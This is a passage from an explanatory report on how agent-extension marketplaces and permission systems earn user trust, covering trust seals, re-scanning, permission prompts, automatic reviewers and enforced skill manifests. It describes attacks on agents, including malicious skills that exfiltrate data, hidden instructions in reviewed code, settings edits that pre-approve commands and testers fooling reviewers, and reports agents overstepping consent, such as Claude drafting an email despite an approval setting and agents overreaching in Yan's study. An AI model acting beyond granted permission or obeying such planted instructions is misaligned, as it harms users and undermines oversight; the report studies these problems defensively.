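
A seal should raise a person's trust only if

share of trustworthy sites with the seal > share of untrustworthy sites with the seal.

TRUSTe's seal was more common on untrustworthy sites than on trustworthy ones. About 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had it, and 0.38% of the untrustworthy sites did, so seeing the seal should have roughly doubled a visitor's estimate of the odds that a site was untrustworthy.

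Edelman repeated the comparison using only sites that offered downloads or had sign-up forms, in case certified sites had done worse because they were more complex and so had more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. The TRUSTe sites still did worse. TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion, saying that 12% of applicants never earned certification and that all the others had to make changes first. This shows that TRUSTe did some vetting, but a 12% rejection rate doesn't show whether it rejected the right applicants.

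A stronger objection is that TRUSTe and SiteAdvisor measured different things. TRUSTe's rules mostly concerned privacy, so a site could send someone hundreds of emails a week and still keep its seal. Edelman, who served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, argues that SiteAdvisor's tests measured what users cared about. That seems right for judging how a seal affects users, but it makes the result weaker evidence about whether TRUSTe enforced its own rules.

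BBBOnLine did better, probably because it examined applicants in more detail and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. But only three of its certified sites failed the tests, so its better result could be due to chance. Its careful approach was also hard to expand. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates, applicants faced long waits, and the programme later stopped accepting new ones.

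Nobody appears to have repeated this study for badges on agent extensions, but a rough example shows how the same problem could arise. Suppose 10% of honest publishers and 30% of dishonest ones apply for an optional badge, and the store screens them with a scanner as accurate as ClawHub's LLM scanner in Xiong and Zhang's test, which caught 61% of problem skills and cleared 81% of good ones. About 8% of honest publishers would get the badge, compared with nearly 12% of dishonest ones. A publisher with the badge would therefore be more likely to be dishonest than one without it, even though the scanner rejected most dishonest applicants.

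A store can avoid this by checking every listing instead of letting publishers choose whether to take part. The same scanner would then clear 81% of the good skills and 39% of the problem ones, so a clean result would again be weak evidence that a skill is good.

### Pinning, re-scanning and expiry dates

Pinning ensures that users get the same files the reviewers examined. Docker (2025), a software company that runs a curated catalogue of MCP servers, pins each server it builds to a commit, which is a snapshot of the source code with a fingerprint calculated from its contents. Any change to the code produces a different fingerprint. A label such as "latest" doesn't ensure that users get the reviewed files, because a developer can point it at new code.

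But a pinned extension doesn't receive security fixes. Hsu and colleagues followed browser extensions with known vulnerabilities and found that half were still in the store and still vulnerable two years after researchers disclosed the problems. Docker deals with this by checking for new versions every night. AI agents review the changes in each new version, and a critical finding blocks the update, but people make the final decision. The agents work in isolated containers without secrets or direct internet access because the code they review could contain instructions meant to manipulate them.

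This is a sensible compromise between accepting every update automatically and never updating at all. Docker reported that its reviews had found security weaknesses but nothing malicious, and it plans to eventually let the system approve most updates by itself. No one has independently measured how many attacks the reviewers miss. Pinning also can't prevent changes in the behaviour of a service that runs on someone else's computers.

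Re-scanning catches some changes that pinning doesn't prevent. Anthropic scans each new version, and if an administrator allows a skill that failed, the exception covers only that version. A marketplace could also repeat its scans on a schedule, fetching the current dependencies and linked pages each time. Suppose it scanned every 30 days, its scanner caught 61% of problems, and harmful changes arrived at random times. It would then catch 61% of those changes after an average of 15 days, compared with a median of 282 days for malware on the Chrome Web Store. But if the scanner missed the same problems every time, it would never catch the other 39%.

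Finding a problem with an extension doesn't help people who have already installed it unless they are warned. After Zenity reported the malicious skills on skills.sh, the companies involved took them down, but anyone who had installed one still had to delete it by hand. Chrome can disable malware remotely, and Microsoft uninstalls malicious VS Code extensions from users' machines. An agent could check its installed skills against a list of removed ones each time it starts. This would give the marketplace considerable power over users' tools, and scanners raise many false alarms, so the agent should disable only skills that human reviewers have confirmed as malicious.

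Expiry dates would make the age of an approval visible. A badge could lapse after a fixed period, or as soon as the extension gets a new version or a new owner. A fixed period suits extensions that depend on outside services, because the store may have no way of knowing when those change. But the workload would be large. ClawHub had 65,175 listings in June 2026, so renewing every approval every 90 days would take about 724 reviews a day. Automated scans could handle that number, but human reviewers probably couldn't check that many carefully unless the store limited their reviews to popular skills and those with wide reach.

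### Curated catalogues and liability for the store

A curated catalogue keeps the workload manageable by listing fewer extensions. It suits common jobs, such as extracting tables from PDF files, where users need one good skill and gain little from a choice of 50. It serves people with unusual needs less well, and they may return to an open marketplace or install something straight from a stranger's code repository. The history of BBBOnLine's privacy seal suggests that careful review and wide coverage are hard to combine. Docker tries to offer both by listing servers from known publishers and from the community, labelling which is which, and reviewing the code of both. The label shows who published a server but, like a company name in the browser's address bar, it isn't evidence about what the code does.

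Edelman also suggested that a certifier should be liable for its worst errors if it failed to take reasonable care. TRUSTe earned a fee when it certified a site and nothing when it refused, and it told users in its terms not to rely on the certification. Agent marketplaces currently place much of the risk on other parties. Novaknown quotes Anthropic's directory terms, under which the company has no obligation to monitor what developers list, and developers agree to cover Anthropic against claims.

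The case for holding stores liable is that a store can examine an extension once on behalf of thousands of users, most of whom couldn't do it themselves. But many marketplaces are free and open to anyone, and they might accept only large companies or close if they risked a lawsuit over every listing. A law that penalised imperfect reviews could also encourage stores to stop reviewing.

Holding a store liable for the claims it makes seems more workable than holding it liable for everything it lists. A store could still offer unreviewed extensions if it labelled them clearly, but it would have to show that it had taken reasonable care before calling one "verified" or "safe". Some stores would probably drop their badges, but users would lose little if those badges had no careful review behind them.

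Edelman's more modest proposal was to make certifiers publish the complaints they receive, or to have a regulator collect them. TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything. A marketplace could likewise publish how many reports it receives, how long it takes to act on them and how many approved extensions it later removes. This would cost far less than reviewing every skill by hand, and outsiders could use the figures to compare different stores' approvals.

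## Asking for permission while the agent works

An approved extension can do harm even if nobody changes its files or the services behind it, because the agent keeps using it for new jobs. A tool that emails a sales brochure to one person today could email a file of passwords to someone else tomorrow. Someone deciding whether to install it can't accept the first email and refuse the second, because nobody knows yet what the agent will try to send. Many agents therefore also ask for run-time consent, which a person gives when the agent is about to act, much as a phone asks before an app uses the camera.

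### The consent gap

Li and colleagues define the consent gap, the mismatch between what users approve and what they permit, by comparing two sets of actions. The set D contains the actions that a skill declares in its description and header. The set A contains everything the agent can do, such as changing files, using the network and running programs. Users consider D when they install the skill, but the skill can then direct the agent to do anything in A. The gap is

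A \ D,

meaning every action in A that is not in D. For a skill that makes GIFs, D might contain only reading one image and writing another. On an ordinary laptop, A also includes downloading a program and encrypting the user's documents, which is how the GIF skill described earlier could deliver ransomware.

A skill's author can declare a smaller set of actions by listing tools in the header, but the open standard doesn't specify how agents should use the list. Claude Code uses it when deciding whether a tool may run, while Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building other agents, ignores it. Li and colleagues argue that an unenforced list leaves users worse informed than no list, because it may give them false confidence.

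Isolating the agent narrows the gap by shrinking A. Run-time consent leaves A unchanged but lets the user check individual actions, using facts that didn't exist at installation. For Server Caretaker, the hypothetical honest skill that deletes old files with an administrator's key, the important fact is which directory the agent is about to delete, and no scan of the skill could have predicted that.

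### Constant prompts or a hidden reviewer

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried out five commercial agents. Twelve proposals reduced the work of setting permissions, 11 expressed rules in a formal language, and 12 enforced them without relying on a language model's judgement, but none did all three. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

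The commercial agents were Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. Michael and Roesner found that these products tended either to interrupt the user constantly or to leave the decision to a model that the user couldn't see or fully control.

ChatGPT's chat mode asked the user to approve every action that a permission covered, and the user could not approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser. It opened Gmail without asking for permission, although the chat mode had to ask.

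Claude had a "Needs approval" setting, but it once created an email draft under that setting without asking. Claude said it had inferred permission from the user's request. Although a draft does little harm and the inference may well have been right, the setting implied that the user would decide. The only way to prevent such exceptions was to block the tool completely.

Users also had trouble withdrawing consent. Michael and Roesner found no way within the app to revoke a Cowork session's access to a folder, and an old session still had its access when they reopened it. Codex handled automatic review more openly, with a switch that was off by default, but the switch applied to every tool in the session.

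Michael and Roesner tested the agents in May and June 2026, and the products have changed since. In August, Anthropic began making automatic review the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October, it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. It argued mainly that people weren't paying much attention to permission prompts.

### Approval fatigue

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Nearly all the requests may be harmless, so these rates alone don't show that people are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they don't approve every kind of request as readily.

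In a more direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

If testers refused about 3% of other prompts, as ordinary users do, they spotted danger somewhat better than chance but still approved most dangerous actions. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, and the testers may have cared less about a test environment than about their own files. The fall from 17% to 5% looks like habituation, although people who click quickly may also see more prompts in a session. Even with these reservations, 13.6% is far too low for prompts to serve as the main protection.

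Many people avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes similar behaviour inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users let Codex run any command beginning with "python". That rule is broader than it looks, because a Python program can do almost anything, including deleting files or sending them elsewhere. Frequent prompts can therefore lead people to grant more access than they would have given to an agent that asked less often.

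### How software practitioners decide

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Among those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them, and 20.6% that they approve by default. One interviewee complained that prompts defeat the purpose of working faster "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

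People described sensible ways to decide which requests need attention. About 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at unexpected requests. Nearly everyone (98%) was more willing to grant read-only access, and 81% were more willing when the request had clear limits. People also considered whether a request fit the task. Checking that fit would help against Kitchen Units, the recipe converter that steals passwords, if the prompt showed it opening the settings folder.

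But familiarity and deadlines weaken these habits. A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee, who had three hours to deliver some work, described reading nothing and shipping whatever passed a test. Respondents reported their own behaviour, so the 47.7% figure for careful reading is probably an overestimate.

Salerno and colleagues apply this to agents that learn from past decisions. If someone approved 20 similar requests because they were tired, an agent shouldn't conclude that they want it to approve the next one automatically.

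Refusals can be ambiguous too. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex while debugging. The agent then stopped asking and tried another method, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Another method helps if it avoids a sensitive file, but not if it reaches that file with a different command. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting people choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

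### Letting a model review the requests

An automatic reviewer is a second model that approves or blocks the agent's actions. Claude Code's reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the tools' output, where an attacker could hide instructions. A quick first pass flags anything doubtful, and a slower second pass reasons about the flagged actions.

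In the experiment with paid testers, this reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do more than the user had authorised, but with so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. The reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. It sometimes treated a loosely related request or an earlier approval as permission, so a version of the consent gap can reappear in the system meant to close it. For example, a user's request to "clean up" some proposed code changes doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

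OpenAI combines a reviewer with a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks Codex can reach. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions. Codex ran 9,280 inside the sandbox and sent 720 to the reviewer, which approved 713. After the seven refusals, Codex found another way four times and stopped to ask the user three times. With manual approval, it would have asked 720 times. The sandbox made most approval decisions unnecessary, which suggests that limiting an agent's reach saves users more attention than improving its permission prompts.

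In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer caught 90% of constructed cases in which Codex went too far. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer is never shown actions inside the sandbox and that testers misled it into approving commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

Automatic review may protect users better than their own responses to permission prompts, but it is fairer to call it delegation than consent to each action, because users never see most of the actions. To delegate meaningfully, they need to know that a model is deciding and be able to see or change its rules.

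### Rules that people write in advance

A person could also decide in advance which kinds of action an agent may take. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared this approach with the other two. The 113 participants were in the United States and didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, a trip to the airport and tidying up afterwards.

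The agent attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond those tasks. The seven were attempts to buy a $25 lounge pass, buy $12 of travel insurance, read bank transactions, read private messages, delete an old timesheet, post publicly that the user was travelling, and call the airport.

One group approved or refused every action. A second group had an automatic reviewer, which allowed eight harmless actions and sent the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the user. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

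| Permission design | People | Average prompts | Overreach blocked | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Automatic review, then the user | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| User-written rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment for the particular actions and their order, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the people who approved every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the people with automatic review (3.2 to 25.8). The second difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts, but once Yan counted the time spent setting them, any time saved was too small to distinguish from chance.

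The agent completed most of the necessary actions in every group, so the first two groups hadn't refused everything. People who were asked to approve each action let through 94% of the necessary actions and about 40% of the overreaching ones, so they could tell the two apart fairly well. This result is more encouraging than Anthropic's, though Yan's participants saw only 18 short, plainly worded prompts.

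### Why "ask" rules protected people so little

The rules failed mainly because people used them to postpone decisions. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Nearly half of the group chose "ask" for all four categories. This is what happened to the 245 overreach actions that the agent attempted in this group:

| Rule | Actions | Went ahead | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
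| Ask | 199 | 133, after the user approved | 66, after the user refused |
| Allow | 15 | 15, automatically | 0 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31, automatically |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

Users approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead. They approved 67% of the overreach actions they saw in prompts, compared with 40% among people who were asked to approve every action and 46% among those with automatic review.

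Part of this gap could be a selection effect, because the most cautious people had chosen "never" and didn't see those prompts. But this can't explain all of it, because 60% of the overreach still went ahead if the 31 actions blocked by "never" rules count as refusals and the 15 that ran under "allow" rules count as approvals. The airport call doesn't explain the gap either, since most people in every group approved it, perhaps because they found it helpful. Without it, the approval rates for prompted overreach were 32% for people asked to approve every action, 40% with automatic review and 61% with user-written rules.

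Yan can't say why the people with rules approved more. Perhaps writing a rule made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. The groups differed in several ways at once, and 19 of the 35 people with rules joined after random assignment had ended. When Yan analysed only the people recruited before then, the gap between user-written rules and approving every action was slightly larger, at 25 points, so the late recruitment probably didn't create it.

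The four categories may have been too broad. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the ride to the airport as well as the lounge pass. But both attempts to read private information were overreach, so a "never" rule there would have blocked nothing else, and still only 10 of the 35 people chose it. When they set the rule, they couldn't have known that both attempts would be overreach.

Participants didn't always keep to their stated limits when prompted. Before the task, they said how they would want an assistant to handle some of the same actions. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" was later prompted about the action because they had set its category to "ask", and they approved it in 24 of those cases. This makes it hard to take at face value the finding in Salerno and colleagues' survey that 59% of respondents say they would never let an agent see their email or other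 personal information.

All three groups reported feeling similarly in control, so a permission system that people find reassuring may still protect them poorly. The simulation involved no real money or messages. People might be stricter with their own, or less strict after months of prompts.

Yan's study used fixed categories for the 18 actions, but a real agent would have to work out which rule applies to each tool. Yan also built a program that does this by giving a language model the tool's name, description and inputs. In a test of "never" rules, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. It relied on descriptions written by the tools' developers, and Yan didn't test deliberately misleading ones.

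### One email with a bounded permission

Yan suggests narrower rules, such as letting an agent message one recipient freely but requiring it to ask before messaging anyone new. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, an experimental program that sits between an agent and its MCP servers. ConLeash is designed to replace "Always allow this tool" with similarly limited permissions.

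ConLeash describes each tool call by four things: where the information comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does, such as reading, writing or deleting. An earlier approval covers a new call only if all four parts fit within it:

source ⊑ approved source, destination ⊑ approved destination, sensitivity ⊑ approved sensitivity, and effects ⊑ approved effects.

The symbol ⊑ means "is no broader than". For example, a file is narrower than its folder, and the folder is narrower than the whole disk. If the new call is broader in any respect, ConLeash asks for permission again.

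Suppose a user writes a rule that forbids sending files from outside the project folder to external recipients, then asks an agent to answer a customer's product inquiry. The table compares ConLeash with an agent whose user has clicked "Always allow" for the email and search tools.

| What the agent tries to do | After "Always allow" | With ConLeash |
|---|---|---|
| Email the brochure to the customer | Runs | Asks, and offers limits on the attachments and the recipient |
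| Search the sales folder for prices | Runs | Asks, and the user allows searches in that folder |
| Search the sales folder again | Runs | Runs, because the earlier approval covers it |
| Search the user's whole home folder | Runs | Asks, because the source is broader |
| Compress a private file from the home folder and email it out | Runs | Blocks the email, because it breaks the user's rule |

Even if the tired user approves the search of the home folder, the rule blocks the last email. Compressing the file doesn't get it past the rule, because ConLeash marks data from a sensitive source and anything made from that data.

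The protection in the last row depends on a firm "never" rule, which Yan's participants rarely chose. The ConLeash researchers asked people to write such rules, and the program correctly enforced 45 of the 48. It failed on vague ones such as "don't touch my photos". The study doesn't show how many people would write a rule without being asked.

### How well ConLeash worked

Li, Khabra and colleagues tested ConLeash on 984 sequences of tool calls. A language model generated the sequences from the tools of 13 real MCP servers, and the researchers reviewed them. ConLeash made the right decision on 98.2% of 3,538 steps. It let through 98.3% of the calls that stayed within earlier permissions and caught 99.4% of the calls that should have led to a prompt or a block. It was weaker on the 141 sequences that broke a user-written rule, getting every step right in about 84% of them.

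These figures mainly show that ConLeash applies its own definition of a boundary consistently, because the researchers used the same definition to decide the right answers. The same applies to their test on 50 real sessions from six developers, in which ConLeash caught 278 of 291 boundary crossings and Claude Code's automatic reviewer stopped six. Many crossings were probably harmless, such as writing to a second project folder, and the automatic reviewer checks for dangerous actions, not unfamiliar ones. If ConLeash had prompted the user at each crossing it caught, it would have interrupted a session of about 29 calls five or six times.

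Sixteen people then tried both ConLeash and an ordinary interface with the choices "Allow", "Deny" and "Always allow". They chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary interface. With ConLeash, every lasting permission had limits, and 41.9% of the calls ran without a new prompt because an earlier permission covered them. Fifteen preferred ConLeash, and one had no preference.

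This study is good evidence that people will use narrower permissions when an agent offers them, as many phone users did with location access. It is weaker evidence that these permissions make people safer, because the main results cover which buttons people chose and what they liked, not whether they refused more of the harmful requests. The sample was also small and came from university mailing lists and LinkedIn.

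Li, Khabra and colleagues assume that the MCP servers aren't malicious, so ConLeash mainly protects people from an agent that misuses a legitimate tool. This is a serious limitation for someone judging a stranger's extension. ConLeash can check that the agent is sending the brochure to the right customer, but not what the server does after receiving it. A malicious email server could send a second copy to an attacker, as the email skill described earlier did.

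### What run-time consent adds to a safety score

A safety score helps someone decide whether to install an extension, and a run-time check may catch some of what the scan missed. The earlier catalogue example gives a rough idea of how much. In that example, people installed 400 problem skills without scores and 297 with scores from the LLM scanner. Suppose each of these skills later attempts one visibly dangerous action, and the run-time check catches such actions as often as in Anthropic's experiment.

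| Run-time check | Harmful actions with no score | Harmful actions with the LLM scanner's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 297 |
| User approves prompts (13.6% caught) | 346 | 257 |
| User has already seen 50 prompts (5% caught) | 380 | 282 |
| Automatic reviewer (89% caught) | 44 | 33 |

In this example, prompts alone prevent less harm than the score does, and the automatic reviewer prevents far more than either. The table's estimates for all the run-time checks are optimistic, because they assume that any danger is visible at run time, including anything hidden from the scanner. The 89% figure also comes from the reviewer's maker. The experiment didn't test malicious extensions, whose authors could study the reviewer and disguise their commands.

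A score could also help an agent decide when to ask the user for permission. In the same catalogue, the LLM scanner flagged about a fifth of the skills, and those contained 61% of the problems. The agent could ask about more of the actions from flagged skills and fewer of those from unflagged ones. It would still have to check irreversible actions by unflagged skills, because those skills contain the other 39% of the problems.

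Permission prompts are least useful when a skill does its harm inside a script. The agent might ask to run a program that extracts tables from an invoice. The request seems reasonable for the task, but neither the user nor the agent sees that the program also copies a password. Only a limit on what the program can reach, such as a sandbox without network access, would stop it. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that Codex's sandbox sets the technical limits and its approval policy determines when the agent must ask to go beyond them.

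An extension may also be able to interfere with the permission system. Li and colleagues describe attacks that edit an agent's settings to approve dangerous operations in advance. In one case, the security company Check Point found that a malicious code repository could make Claude Code run commands at startup, before showing the user any trust prompt. Run-time consent can work only if the agent keeps its permission settings where extensions can't change them.

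## An install screen that supports meaningful consent

An install screen could show people the facts that a safety score leaves out, before an extension has any access. For example, a hypothetical skill named Inbox Sorter files new emails into folders such as Bills and Travel, using a page of instructions and a short script. This example assumes that the agent already has a login to the user's mailbox and can enforce separate limits for each skill, though most agents can't enforce such limits yet.

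### One screen, line by line

| Part of the screen | What the user reads |
|---|---|
| Reach | With full access, it can read every new email, including bank and medical messages, and move it to another folder. A mistake could hide a bill or a security alert. Your agent will stop it from sending or deleting email, opening your files or contacting websites. |
| Signs of harmful intent | The scanner found no sign that the author means harm. In tests, it missed about 4 in 10 problem skills. |
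| Who checked it | The marketplace scanned version 2.3 on November 28, 2026. No person has reviewed it. |
| Not checked | Nobody has checked whether a trick email could mislead it, or how it works with your other skills. |
| Your choice | Sort by sender and subject only (selected). Let it read whole emails. Don't install. |
| Changing your mind | You can remove it at any time in Settings. Emails stay where it moved them. |

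The line about reach describes consequences instead of technical access because meaningful consent requires people to understand what they agree to. NVIDIA's *Write Skill Cards People Can Trust* gives authors similar advice. It replaces "The skill uses APIs" with a sentence naming the data a skill sends, the service that receives it and the data that should stay private. The promise about what the agent will stop belongs on the screen only if the agent actually blocks those actions.

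The line on harmful intent gives users relevant information and indicates how far to trust it. The "4 in 10" figure comes from the best scanner in Xiong and Zhang's test, and a marketplace would need to measure the figure for its own scanner.

Naming the version and date makes the user's agreement specific. ClawHub already publishes much of this information. Its audit page for one skill gives the version (0.2.4), the verdict (benign), the confidence (high), the date and time, and the language model that produced the verdict. The installer would also have to pin the skill to the checked files and show the screen again if an update needed more access.

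The list of unchecked matters stops people from assuming that a scan covered everything. Two skills can be harmless separately but dangerous together. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) explains that skills can exchange data through files and through the text the agent is working from. Inbox Sorter can't contact a website, but an email it has read might still be in the agent's working text when another skill publishes a web page. The paper also presents a scanner that looks for such combinations among a user's installed skills, so a marketplace could eventually replace part of the list with a scan result.

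The narrower option gives the user an alternative to refusing the skill. Sender and subject are enough to file most newsletters and bills. The screen selects this option by default because many people will press the button without reading. The last line on the screen covers withdrawing consent and explains what removing the skill can't undo.

The screen has about 130 words and takes roughly half a minute to read. People in Kelley and colleagues' laboratory sessions looked at Android's permission screen for an average of 3.19 seconds, long enough to read about 13 words at a typical speed. A user who read that little of this screen would learn little more than that the skill can read bank emails. The most serious consequence therefore has to come first, and the preselected choice has to be safe for someone who reads no further.

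Nobody has tested this screen. Pandey and colleagues sketch a similar profile for a hypothetical skill that uploads reports. The profile lists each capability with the evidence for it, and includes a suggestion that a reviewer check how sensitive the report is and whether the destination is authorised. They leave open whether such a profile would help users make better decisions.

### The same skill as "87/100"

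Suppose a marketplace showed only "87/100" beside Inbox Sorter. The table compares what a user could learn from each design.

| User's question | "87/100" | Install screen |
|---|---|---|
| Which of 20 email sorters should I look at first? | Yes, if the scores are accurate | Too slow |
| Can it read my bank emails? | No answer | Yes |
| Can it send them to anyone? | No answer | Yes, if the agent enforces the limit |
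| Did the scanner find signs of malice? | No answer | Yes |
| Does the check cover the version I'm getting? | No answer | Yes |
| What might the check have missed? | No answer | Partly |
| Can I use it with less access? | No answer | Yes |
| Is the author honest? | No answer | No answer |

The extension could have lost the 13 points because it can access the mailbox, its script contains a doubtful line or it has no licence. The screen doesn't show whether the author is honest either, but it lets the user limit the damage if the author is dishonest.

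The number is still useful for choosing which skills to examine. Few users will read 20 install screens, and a rough ranking can cut the list to three, but it has to put good skills near the top. agentskill.sh gives a 0 to several security tools, including skill-security-scanner and a skill from the security company Trail of Bits for writing code-checking rules. Scanners often wrongly flag the attack examples in such tools as attacks, so a user who sorted by score might never see these tools.

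Two short labels can do better than one number in a search result. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* describes an audit status, for how the user should respond, and a risk level, for how much power the skill has. A publishing skill might show "Review" and "Medium" because it does what it claims but can act through the user's account. These labels nearly separate threat from exposure, but a skill can get a "High" risk level for wide access, severe findings or signs of malice, so the risk level still mixes the two. A result for Inbox Sorter could keep them separate by showing "No threat found. Reads email."

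### Why authors' declarations can't fill the screen

The line about reach shouldn't simply copy what the skill's author declares, though that would be easiest. The only field in a skill's header that resembles a permission list is "allowed-tools". Agent Skills' *Specification*, the current standard for the format, defines it as a list of tools that are "pre-approved to run" and marks it as experimental. Listing a tool there can remove permission prompts, but it doesn't restrict the skill to the listed tools. The agent platform Dreadnode describes the field as advisory and doesn't enforce it.

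Few authors use it. Of the 6,061 skills whose headers Pandey and colleagues could read, only 770 (12.7%) declared anything. The researchers compared these declarations with the capabilities that their scanner inferred from each skill's files:

| Declaration | Skills | Share of the 770 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the files | 166 | 22% |
| Only understated the skill's reach | 300 | 39% |
| Only overstated it | 147 | 19% |
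| Understated some capabilities and overstated others | 157 | 20% |

59% of the declarations left out something the skill could do. A screen based on declarations would be accurate for 166 of the 6,061 skills, or less than 3%.

The scanner's inferences may be wrong, but test runs also found undeclared capabilities. Of 91 declaring skills that used at least one comparable capability when the researchers ran them, 54 used a kind that the author hadn't declared. Some of the omissions are probably innocent. Shell and network access were the capabilities that authors most often understated, and an author who lists the shell might reasonably think that this covers network access, since shell commands can reach the internet.

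Getting more authors to declare tools wouldn't necessarily help. ClawHub's authors declared them almost twice as often as SkillsMP's (17.7% against 9.9%), but 88% of ClawHub's declarations understated the skill's reach, compared with 31% on SkillsMP.

Phone app developers usually erred by requesting too many permissions. Android blocked anything an app hadn't requested, so an app that left out a permission it needed soon broke. But a skill works just as well when its author declares nothing, and a short list of permissions makes it look safer. Declaring too much is also risky, because it can turn off prompts for tools the skill doesn't need.

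The field also can't express access to passwords or login details, the most important thing to know about an email skill. An author can mention such needs in a separate free-text note of up to 500 characters, but software can't reliably check prose against a skill's behaviour.

A marketplace could write the description instead of the author. Tank extracts permissions from a skill's code and deducts two points out of ten if the code uses any that the author didn't declare. Pandey and colleagues suggest that an independent assessor could produce a profile from the skill's files and sign it for one version. This would remove the author's incentive to understate what the skill does. But even a careful profile only estimates what a skill is likely to do, so it can't justify a line on the install screen about what the skill cannot do.

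### What enforced permissions would need

The screen can promise that Inbox Sorter can't send email only if something outside the skill stops it from doing so. *An agent skill can hand a stranger your shell*, by the security company grith, which sells such a product, describes what this would take. The skill may request access, but only the agent's owner can grant it. Each permission has to name particular files, websites, programs or passwords, because "may read" doesn't tell anyone which folders the skill can read. The limits must also apply to any program the skill starts, or a permitted Python script could do whatever the skill may not. The system should deny anything not on the permission list and record what the skill attempted.

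Parts of this already exist. Claude Code applies rules that deny an action before rules that allow it, and according to Anthropic's documentation, the program enforces them regardless of what the model has been told. But *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) finds that detailed permission control is uncommon in practice. One agent it examined, IronClaw, offers only four broad permissions. grith's product limits the agent as a whole and can't yet trace an action to the skill that caused it, so it couldn't set tighter limits for Inbox Sorter than for the skill beside it.

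*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the most complete test. Its system gives each skill a manifest, a file that lists the skill's permissions and marks each one "allow", "confirm" or "deny". Before the agent uses a tool, the system translates the request into a permission and looks for it in the manifest. For a shell command, a language model also reads any script involved and works out what it would do. In one test, an attacker had added a "backup" step to a skill for editing Word documents, with a script that would have sent the document to a stranger's server. The system blocked it because the manifest didn't list permission to send data to the web.

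Pan and colleagues ran three agents on 50 skills from an existing test set, SkillInject, which provides a clean version of each skill and versions with harmful instructions added. When the instructions blended in with the skill's normal work, the attacks succeeded in 35.3% of runs without SkillGuard and 20.7% with it. For obvious instructions, the rate fell from 36.7% to 18.0%. The agents' success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 87.1% to 80.6%. All of that loss came from Codex, which dropped from 97.6% to 78.0%, probably because some manifests left out permissions that the work needed.

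The real benefit could be higher, because Pan and colleagues automatically approved every prompt for a declared permission, and a careful user might have refused some. It could also be lower, because they wrote the manifests themselves from the clean version of each skill, and a malicious author would declare the permissions the attack needs.

SkillGuard missed one attack that is directly relevant to Inbox Sorter. An altered email skill told the agent to forward every message in the inbox to an outside address "for monitoring", and SkillGuard allowed it because the skill already had permission to send email. Limiting which websites a skill can contact, as Pan and colleagues propose, wouldn't have stopped this attack, because the stolen messages would leave through the user's normal email service. The permission would have to limit the recipients, as ConLeash does, or rule out sending altogether.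 Ruling it out wouldn't inconvenience the user, because an email sorter doesn't need to send anything.

Other proposals offer stronger guarantees in theory. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* describes a sandbox in which a skill can't reach anything it hasn't declared, even if it tries to gain more access while running. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) would have the agent reject any skill whose signature doesn't match its contents, and require an explicit, recorded decision before an irreversible action. These designs keep a skill within its declaration but don't ensure that the declaration is reasonable, since a skill that asks for access to everything would still comply.

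### Skill cards and permission manifests

Skill cards could supply part of the screen. A skill card is a short, human-readable description of a skill's purpose, owner, risks and version. According to OpenClaw, every skill published on ClawHub now comes with one, and ClawHub verifies the contents instead of relying on the publisher's own account. However, much of that verification comes from the same scanners and language model that produce ClawHub's verdicts.

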